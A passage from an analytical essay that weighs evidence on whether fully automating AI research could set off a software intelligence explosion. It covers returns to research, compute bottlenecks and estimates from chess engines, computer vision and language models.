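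- **From human learning to the limit: 4 to 10 orders.** Forethought lists seven ways to improve on human learning. For example, it guesses that more data could bring a gain of between 10 and 100,000 times, and better data a gain of between 3 and 300 times. Multiplying all seven ranges gives 4 to 14 orders, and Forethought lowers the top to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

Forethought acknowledges that much of this is guesswork, and it would far exceed anything on record. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or just under three orders of magnitude.

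Forethought then assumes that the loop gain falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. (Forethought calls this quantity r, but it already includes the response of research effort to better software, so it corresponds to G here.) If the loop gain starts at 1.2, Forethought's median, it falls to one after a sixth of those doublings. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the midpoint of the range, progress accelerates until software is about 70 times as efficient and then slows down. Forethought also thinks it possible that the loop gain stays near its starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. With the same initial loop gain and limit, progress would then keep accelerating for another eight orders of magnitude.

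Forethought's simulations combine the steady decline with ranges for the other parameters. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that full automation on fixed hardware would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20 per cent for at least ten years. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures, which depend heavily on the assumed path of the loop gain.

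On fixed hardware, software might also stop improving much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that training algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest systems but only 1.5 for small ones. Software efficiency then depends on the size of the system, so it is not a single quantity.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals computing power times the smaller of computing power and software efficiency. With 100 units of computing power, raising software efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more chips. But the historical pattern may have another cause. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large systems because they expected more chips every year, and they might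 find other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

### Better at research or better at everything?

Software efficiency can accelerate even if AI systems' progress in medicine or law does not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into software research, so broad capabilities do not affect G.

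The link between the two is the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by one per cent. If it is constant, broad capabilities accelerate whenever software does. Now write σ for the percentage change in the pass-through itself for each one per cent rise in software efficiency. With constant outside inputs, broad capabilities accelerate only if:

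β(G − 1) + σ > 0

Even a small fall in the pass-through can keep broad capabilities from accelerating while software itself speeds up. With full automation, r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, β is about 0.42 and the first term is about 0.08, so a fall of more than about 6 per cent with each doubling of software efficiency would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues think σ is probably close to zero, because the ECI has risen almost in proportion to the logarithm of computing power across many orders of magnitude. This evidence is limited because it comes from benchmarks, which need not track economic value. The inference also depends on better algorithms affecting capabilities in the same way as more computing power, which Gundlach's results call into question.

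Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to begin in fields such as software and mathematics, where AI systems can easily check their results, before it becomes broad. AI might solve old mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier fields. But a narrow system could also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly help in all the other fields.

### Do smarter researchers count as more researchers?

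Better software can make AI researchers more numerous, faster or more able, and combining these into the single quantity of research effort used so far requires an exchange rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the formula C^γ K, where C stands for capabilities and K for the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Epoch AI research from 2023 implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 if C is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point on the index is then worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the AI researchers.

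This gives a rough check on Forethought's conversion. If one per cent more software efficiency raises capabilities by 6.5 per cent, it raises effective AI labour by about 1 to 2 per cent through ability alone. Forethought's figure of 2 is at the top of that range. The agreement is weak evidence, because the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

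Speed and numbers are easier to compare, but even they aren't interchangeable. In Forethought's scenario, 30 AI researchers replace each human one. Each is as able as the human and thinks 30 times as fast, so the lab has 900 times as much labour. Under Forethought's median assumptions, which allow for duplicated work and the need to run experiments, the extra numbers speed up progress 2.8-fold and the extra speed 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. By the same formula, 900 times as many researchers at human speed would speed up progress only 7.7-fold, while the original number thinking 900 times as fast would speed it up 30-fold. The effect of a 900-fold rise in research labour therefore depends on how much of the rise comes from numbers and how much from speed.

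Ability is even harder to convert into a number of researchers. If a problem is beyond a researcher's ability, a thousand copies of that researcher may all fail at it, and then no number of copies can replace one researcher who can solve it.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the threshold condition requires knowing only how much research effort rises with the next small gain in capabilities, not a full solution. A lab could in principle measure this with a randomised trial in which some teams work with a newer model and others with an older one. Together with r, this measurement could show whether the software loop is above one now. To forecast how long it would stay there, one would also need the exchange rate for AI researchers far more able than any that exist, which no trial can measure in advance.

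## Does the threshold still apply when research needs computing power for experiments?

The loop gain, G, still has to exceed one, but an r above one may no longer be enough, even with full automation. To find out whether a new training method works, AI researchers have to train models with it, and that takes chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments. If better software gives a lab more AI researchers but no more experiments, research effort rises less than in proportion to the number of researchers, and η falls below one. How far it falls depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

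### A fixed discount on r

Write L for cognitive labour, the combined work of human and AI researchers, and let K now stand for experimental compute, the computing power that experiments use. The simplest way to combine the two is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

E = K^ε L^(1−ε)

Here ε is the compute elasticity of research effort, and 1 − ε is its labour elasticity. With full automation on fixed hardware, labour L grows in proportion to software efficiency while compute K stays the same, so η = 1 − ε. If ε is 0.67, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 26 per cent.

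One can estimate ε from budgets. A lab that spends well divides its money between chips and researchers so that an extra dollar spent on either buys the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity then equals its share of spending. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for AI research in 2025, guess that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of what AI labs spend on research, and they use the midpoint, 0.67.

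This cuts G to a third of r, so r has to exceed three before progress can sustain its own acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimate from laboratory data that r is about 0.96, which gives a G of about 0.32. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI are higher, between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at those values full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided that no other bottleneck emerged. With the compute discount, G is only 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows down instead.

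### When labour runs out of experiments

In a Cobb-Douglas function, the discount stays the same however many AI researchers the lab adds. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, lets it change:

E = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case, ρ is zero and the elasticity is one. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. Bakers and ovens are complements, because if a bakery keeps hiring bakers but never buys another oven, its bread output soon stops growing.

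Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for an explosion on fixed hardware. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Labour and compute are | Elasticity of substitution | η as AI labour grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| substitutes | above 1 | rises towards 1 | r > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | stays at 1 − ε | r > 1/(1 − ε) |
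| complements | below 1 | falls towards 0 | none, if ideas get harder to find |

With complements, the fixed stock of compute caps research effort. As the lab nears this cap, η approaches zero, and so does G, however high r is. The only exception is if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### What the spending of four laboratories implies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the change in relative prices over that decade, when computing power became far cheaper but researchers' wages did not fall. If labs can easily replace thinking with computing, they should have shifted their budgets heavily towards compute.

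Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute goes with about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, the inputs are strong substitutes and the threshold is again r = 1.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may learn little from tests on small models and need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if researchers can't do without these experiments. This version's estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers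 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The choice of a third doesn't affect the estimate, because a constant factor drops out of the regression, but keeping the fraction fixed means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as they acknowledge. Without changes in that number, the data can't show how labs respond to the price of experiments. Since the regression also controls for training compute, relative prices can explain only headcount, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects how many people the labs employed rather than how they used experiments.

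The first estimate is not robust either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, which would make the inputs complements, and with a standard error of about 0.1 it is also compatible with Cobb-Douglas. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

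They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager expects progress to be 1.5 times as fast with both doubled and 1.1 times as fast with only the researchers doubled, then η, the labour elasticity at the lab's present mix of researchers and compute, is ln 1.1/ln 1.5, or about 0.24.

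### How much speed-up fits under the ceiling?

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the ceiling could be high even if the inputs are complements. He was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited a study of American manufacturing with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were like that, and compute and labour started with equal weight, adding any number of AI researchers could make progress at most about six times as fast. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. He expects the value for AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0, and at −0.2 the ceiling is about 30 times today's pace.

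Some of Davidson's reasons for a value near zero are stronger than others. The best is that economists have measured what happens when a factory gets more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Their data also typically cover a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could multiply cognitive labour many thousands of times. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. Finally, he finds a ceiling below ten implausible because unlimited thinking would let a lab design better experiments, make them smaller and stop failures early. This last reason is an intuition, though he discussed the possibilities with AI researchers.

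The ceiling of about 30 also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. A comment on Davidson's post gives the example of an imaginary lab with today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob. With that lab as the starting point, the same formula would cap progress at a few times Bob's pace, which real labs exceed many times over. The true ceiling is higher than equal weights imply if labour is scarce at the start, and lower if compute is scarce. Using Ho and Whitfill's compute share of 0.67 as the weight lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from about 30 to about 7.

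More importantly, the threshold still does not apply when the ceiling is high. The table uses Davidson's assumptions, with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights. The last column shows the return to research needed to keep G above one.

| AI labour multiplied by | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | Research effort, ρ = −0.2 | η at ρ = −0.2 | r needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
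| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 0.09 | 11 |

A lab that suddenly gained a thousand times as much cognitive labour would have ten times the research effort, but its progress would then slow down unless r was above five. Davidson accepts that a bottleneck could stop the process after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

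### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Davidson's strongest reply does not depend on ρ. Labs need chips to run experiments, and if training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Better software therefore increases both inputs to research.

Let s be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when software efficiency rises by one per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas case:

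η = (1 − ε) + εs

If s is zero, the full discount applies. If s is one, η is one and the threshold is at r = 1 again. That holds for complements too, because when the bakery doubles both its bakers and its ovens, it doubles its bread. If s is between zero and one and the inputs are complements, experiments become the scarcer input and η moves towards s. For example, with r = 1.5 and s = 0.5, G would end up at 0.75.

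The same argument undermines Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. If software made experiments cheaper, their price fell faster than the price of chips, so the labs were responding to a bigger price change than the regression used. The true elasticity of substitution must then be lower. A correction of this kind gives the figure of 0.89.

One objection is that labs use better software to train more capable models on the same chips, rather than to keep training models of the same ability. If a new method must be tested at close to that scale, each experiment needs as much compute as before and s is zero. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years. If these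 experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against milder complementarity between researchers and experiments, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have offset the fall in experiments.

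### Can small experiments find large gains?

The sceptics' best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that all the innovations they tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about eight.

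Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the missing gain to changes that help larger models more. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about 1/29 to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the switch to an early kind of transformer cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, called Chinchilla scaling, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that they could account for. They conclude that a shortage of compute would make such gains harder to discover as well as harder to use.

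Their own experiments partly contradict this. They detected the transformer's growing advantage, worth a factor of 352, with models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, has 671 billion. But they knew in advance which two designs to compare, and a lab searching among thousands of candidates would not. The Chinchilla rule, worth a factor of 3.7, is a better example for the sceptics. It replaced a rule that researchers had derived from smaller experiments. Those experiments misled them because the two rules recommend almost equally efficient training at the scales tested, and the old rule turned out to waste compute only in larger models.

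Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is more pessimistic, based on a review of published advances and some small tests. He calls an advance compute-independent if its benefits appear in small models and continue or increase with scale, and compute-dependent if it does little for small models or harms them. In a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three compute-independent advances together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. He estimates that compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and attributes perhaps 99 per cent of historical gains to them.

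Nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found are the transformer and its derivatives. But if the transformer saves a factor of eight even in tiny models, as Gundlach and colleagues measured, it fits his definition of a compute-independent advance, and little of the 99 per cent remains. Some of his other examples do depend on compute. Multi-query attention, for instance, saves memory, which hardly matters until a model is large.

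Josephson has a better answer to Davidson's point about the past ten years. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small compared with a frontier training run, but huge by the standards of a few years ago. Progress may have continued because experiments kept growing in absolute terms, even as they shrank relative to frontier training runs, and that growth would stop on fixed hardware.

Whether this keeps s low depends on what "large enough" means. If a new method's benefits appear only above a certain level of performance, better software lets a lab reach that level with fewer chips, and s could be close to one. If the benefits appear only above a certain amount of computation, better software doesn't help, and s is close to zero. None of these studies distinguishes between the two possibilities.

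### Evidence from 2026

AI could also save computing power by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system wrote the code for every participant. Human experts worked under the same rules, with up to 40 hours on a single chip. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

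Better judgement about experiments has the same effect as more chips, so this favours Davidson, but it doesn't yet show that s is high. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback that fit on one chip, so their results are weak evidence about experiments that need thousands of chips. Part of the newer models' skill also comes from larger training runs, which a lab with fixed hardware could not keep enlarging. And so far, the recent speed-up has been in reaching a given result with less compute, while the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

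Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether experiments need to grow that fast.

Some forecasts leave out the computing power needed for experiments. One is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which finds a software intelligence explosion in 49 per cent of its simulations. Its model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli warns that it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. Two returns in the model must exceed one for an explosion to occur, and the weaker has a central estimate of 1.07. A Cobb-Douglas discount with ε at 0.67 would reduce that estimate to about 0.35, but it would stay at 1.07 if the computing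 power needed for each experiment fell as fast as software improved.

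## What values does the record of past software progress give?

Most estimates of r for software lie between 0.8 and 3.5, on both sides of the threshold at one. The most reliable estimate, for a chess program, is 0.83. Most estimates for AI are above one, but nearly all of these combine a single average rate of progress with a count of researchers or papers. A shortage of computing power for experiments can also hold the loop gain well below r, so the loop gain may be below one even if r is somewhat above it.

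### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to assume that a field is on a balanced growth path. The boost from rising research effort then exactly offsets the drag from ideas getting harder to find, so in the Jones law:

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A)

Rearranging gives the ratio that the two economists used earlier:

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

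This ratio method doesn't require separate values of λ and β, or even yearly data, so people often use it in fields with poor records. It can be very inaccurate if the field has not settled onto a balanced path. A young field that still has easy ideas to find may improve faster than its growth in research effort could sustain for long, which makes the ratio too high. Erdil and colleagues show that the method works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, because the pace of progress then adjusts quickly to the amount of effort. If λ is small, a field's starting conditions can distort the ratio for many years.

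### The American economy

The best-known estimate of r is for the whole United States economy, not for software. It comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. The paper measures A by total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It measures research effort as a rough number of researchers for each year, calculated by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, a stand-in for a researcher's wage.

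From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so the ratio method gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors used a slightly different calculation with λ set to 1 and found a β of about 3.1, which gives an r of about 0.32. At that β, each time productivity doubles, the country needs between eight and nine times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

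Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data with a version of the Jones law that includes random fluctuations, choosing the parameter values that make the observed history most likely. They estimated r at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 as long as λ is positive.

Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that the correlation between them is 0.974. As a result, the 67 yearly figures contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent figures would. Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times by bootstrapping, a standard way to gauge how much chance affects an estimate. Six of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The researchers could not rule out that λ is zero, in which case research effort, as measured here, has no effect on productivity. The data therefore show how fast one series grew relative to the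 other, but they are only weak evidence that research caused the growth in productivity.

The value of r also depends on how progress is measured. The values 0.25 and 0.32 are based on total factor productivity, not software efficiency, so the fact that they are below one does not show that AI research must fizzle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives Davidson's estimates for computing hardware, which are about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that they may be somewhat too high. Here r is the number of times the cost of computing power halved for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Neither the productivity figures nor the hardware figures can replace data on software.

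### Chess

The best such data come from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its code and the records of how people improved it are public. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues, gives more weight to Stockfish than to any other case.

Whenever developers release an improved version of the chess program Stockfish, they estimate how many points it has gained on the Elo scale, which is normally used to rate chess players. They also know how many points the program gains from more computing time. Together, these figures give a compute-equivalent gain. Doubling the computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so a software improvement of that size counts as one doubling of software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues have 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024. They measure research effort by the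 number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes.

This has three advantages over the data from other fields. The measurements are frequent enough to show how the pace of progress changed when effort did. Tests and efficiency did not rise in lockstep, so λ and β can be estimated separately. And the measurements track how efficiently the program runs, which is closer than training efficiency to what matters for the number of AI researchers a lab can run.

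The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests therefore makes progress about 31 per cent faster, while each doubling of efficiency makes it about 28 per cent slower. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is slightly more than one standard error above this estimate, so the data don't rule out an r above the threshold.

There is some evidence that testing drives progress in Stockfish. If testing had no effect, the model would fit this much better than a version with λ set to zero only about 4 times in 1,000 by chance. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the measurements and used it to predict the rest. It assigned those later measurements a probability about 16 times as high as a model without research effort did, which is a modest advantage for so many data points.

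The ratio method fails when tested on Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. If we ignore random jumps, the fitted parameters imply that 23 per cent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. This suggests that Stockfish's developers were still working through relatively easy ideas and that progress was bound to slow. Stockfish also made a leap in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and leaps of that size are rare under the fitted model.

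It is less clear how well the chess estimate applies to AI research. The estimate uses the number of tests as its input, so it describes what happens when a project runs more experiments, not when it does more thinking. An automated lab on fixed hardware would do far more thinking but perhaps run no more experiments. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against an explosion, which seems right.

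### One growth rate per field

Other fields have nothing like Stockfish's records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average doubling time for software efficiency, taken from earlier studies:

- **Computer vision:** 9 months, from 2012 to 2022.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a system learns by trial and error: 11 months, from 2015 to 2019. This is a measure of sample efficiency.
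- **SAT solvers**, which look for a way to make a logical formula true: 2 years, from 1997 to 2018.
- **Linear programming**, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as a budget: 6.3 years, from 1998 to 2018.

They measured research effort by the number of people who had published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. One growth rate isn't enough to fit the Jones law, which has three parameters, so they used Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible before one looks at the data, and then uses the data to narrow it. Their prior for r was deliberately vague, with a median of exactly one and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

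Even a single growth rate narrowed this range greatly. The medians are 1.4 for computer vision (90 per cent interval 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. Only the interval for SAT solvers, 1.3 to 6.9, excludes one, although Epoch AI says that none of these values differs from one by a statistically significant amount.

The result for SAT solvers is nevertheless one of the least secure, because nobody measured the two-year doubling time directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware had, and from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. The figures imply that the number of authors grew by 7 or 8 per cent a year for both SAT solvers and linear programming, so their values of r differ almost entirely because of the doubling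 times. If SAT solvers had taken three years to double in efficiency, the ratio method would give an r of 2.8 instead of 4.2.

These four estimates are not much better than the ratio method, which gives 1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which effort and efficiency typically both grow exponentially, which the ratio method also assumes. The Bayesian calculation adds an uncertainty interval but doesn't test whether the assumption holds. It did not hold in chess, the only software field with enough data to check. If the ratios for the other four fields were too high by the same factor as in chess, only the one for SAT solvers would still exceed one.

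The value also depends on the measure of progress used. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Replacing Epoch AI's nine months with that figure, while keeping the same growth in the number of authors, lowers the ratio for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.8.

### From computer vision to automated AI research

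Two reports by Forethought turn these results into estimates for AI research as a whole. In the first, from March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start with Epoch AI's values and add a rough value for algorithms in general. A survey of many families of algorithms found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States both grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

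Forethought advises readers to treat this with great caution. Most programmers do not work on improving algorithms. The median is also fragile, because close to half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved and a slightly different selection could have brought it down to almost zero.

Eth and Davidson then argue that r for AI is higher than the data on training efficiency suggest. Labs also improve a system after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. They think this could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities missed by efficiency figures could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r currently lies between 1 and 4. With hardware fixed, they lower this to between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much progress needs large experiments. These ranges are judgements rather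 than calculated results. Multiplying the value for computer vision by both factors, for instance, would give 5.6, which is above the first range.

In the second report, from August 2025, Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden make the adjustments one at a time. Forethought starts here from the estimate for computer vision, which it considers the best available:

| Adjustment | Reason | Value afterwards |
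|---|---|---|
| none | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | more efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | labs improve systems after training | 4 |
| × 0.75 | computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | researchers can no longer look for methods suited to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | by 2030, easy improvements will have become scarcer | 1.2 |

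The final figure in the table is an estimate of the loop gain, G, because it already includes the conversion from training efficiency to research labour and an adjustment for fixed hardware. Applying the full compute discount to it would count the hardware limit twice.

The third adjustment is surprisingly small. If compute made up 67 per cent of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, a Cobb-Douglas discount would multiply the value by 0.33 instead of 0.75. With the other adjustments unchanged, the final value would be about 0.5. Forethought makes a smaller cut based on Davidson's earlier argument that past progress did not depend on a growing number of near-frontier experiments. But if growth in the number of smaller experiments drove much of that progress, the cut should be larger.

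The factor of 9/16 comes from the two doubling times for image recognition, Epoch AI's 9 months and OpenAI's 16. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, so its figure should leave out gains that appear only in larger systems. But the two studies cover different years, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with scale. The last step applies Forethought's steady decline in returns as software approaches its limit, taken here to be about ten orders of magnitude away. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then remove three tenths of 1.7, or about 0.5.

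Forethought divides and multiplies its midpoint of 1.2 by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and treats all values in the range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, about 58 per cent of the range lies above one, which is why Forethought gives odds of roughly 60 per cent that progress would accelerate after full automation. The odds therefore follow from the chosen midpoint and width, and are not an independent finding.

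They also depend heavily on the starting point. Forethought starts from the estimate for computer vision, although Epoch AI, which produced both estimates, trusts the one for chess more. If Forethought had started from the 0.83 estimated for the chess engine Stockfish and made the same proportional adjustments, it would have arrived at about 0.7, with about a one in three chance of acceleration. Some of the adjustments would arguably be different for chess, since the Stockfish data already concern the compute needed to run a program. But the choice between two data sets, one of which contains a single growth rate, accounts for a large part of the difference between a probable explosion and a probable fizzle.

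### Language models

Language models are the field that matters most, since the first AI systems able to do all of a lab's research will probably build on them. Computer vision and chess are proxies for that field. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill made two estimates for language models.

Their first estimate uses the same Bayesian method as before. They measured research effort by the number of papers that OpenAlex classes under both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. They report that the 90 per cent interval for language models also lies above one, although the intervals for the three fields overlap.

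For the second, they replaced papers with the people and computing power that OpenAI employed between 2022 and 2025. They used these continuous growth rates:

- software efficiency: 1.1 a year, or about a tripling
- spending on computing power: 1.3 a year, or a factor of 3.7
- staff: 0.85 a year, or a factor of 2.3

To combine the two inputs, they gave compute the weight of 0.67 already mentioned, the midpoint between two readings of OpenAI's 2024 budget. It contained about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 per cent. The rest is the ratio method:

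growth rate of E = (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The compute share makes little difference to r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 for any share from 59 to 75 per cent. The share has a much larger effect on the discount that converts r into G.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the growth rate of software efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every 8 months. That is close to the rate Ho and Whitfill use, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 22 months. With OpenAI's inputs unchanged, a halving time of 22 months would give an r of 0.33, and one of 2 months would give 3.6. Even the Forethought report's compromise of 6 months, which also draws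 on the falling cost of running language models, would raise r from 0.96 to 1.2.

The periods don't match either, since the efficiency study ends in 2023 and the figures for OpenAI's inputs begin with ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Ho and Whitfill therefore have to assume that efficiency kept growing at a constant rate, and they acknowledge that the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. The ratio could also be too low for the opposite reason to the one in chess. If OpenAI's research effort started growing faster around 2022, the pace of progress may not have caught up by 2025.

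The two estimates of r for language models, 1.9 and 0.96, differ mainly because they measure research effort differently. OpenAI's inputs roughly tripled each year, far faster than the number of papers published in the field would have to grow to give an r of 1.9. Counting papers leaves out most of the experimental compute, while counting OpenAI's inputs leaves out what it learned from other labs and universities. Neither measure covers the total effort behind progress in language models, so neither estimate can be treated as a correction of the other.

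### How many independent estimates are there?

The record of past software progress gives fewer independent values of r than the number of published values suggests. Erdil and colleagues and both Forethought reports use the same figure for computer vision, so their agreement that r exceeds one there is one piece of evidence rather than three. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from paper counts use the same method and, for computer vision and reinforcement learning, the same earlier measurements of progress.

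Forecasts also use these values. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, uses an r of 1.25. Forethought's simulations use the median of 1.2 and the range around it. These forecasts are not separate evidence of an explosion, because each takes the value above one as an assumption.

The table below gives each estimate with its stated range. These ranges understate the error because they leave out errors in measuring effort and progress. The two Forethought estimates already allow for fixed hardware and correspond to G. All the estimates in the table describe research by people, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 calibration also covers the work that AI already does.

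| Subject | Source | Basis | Central value | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
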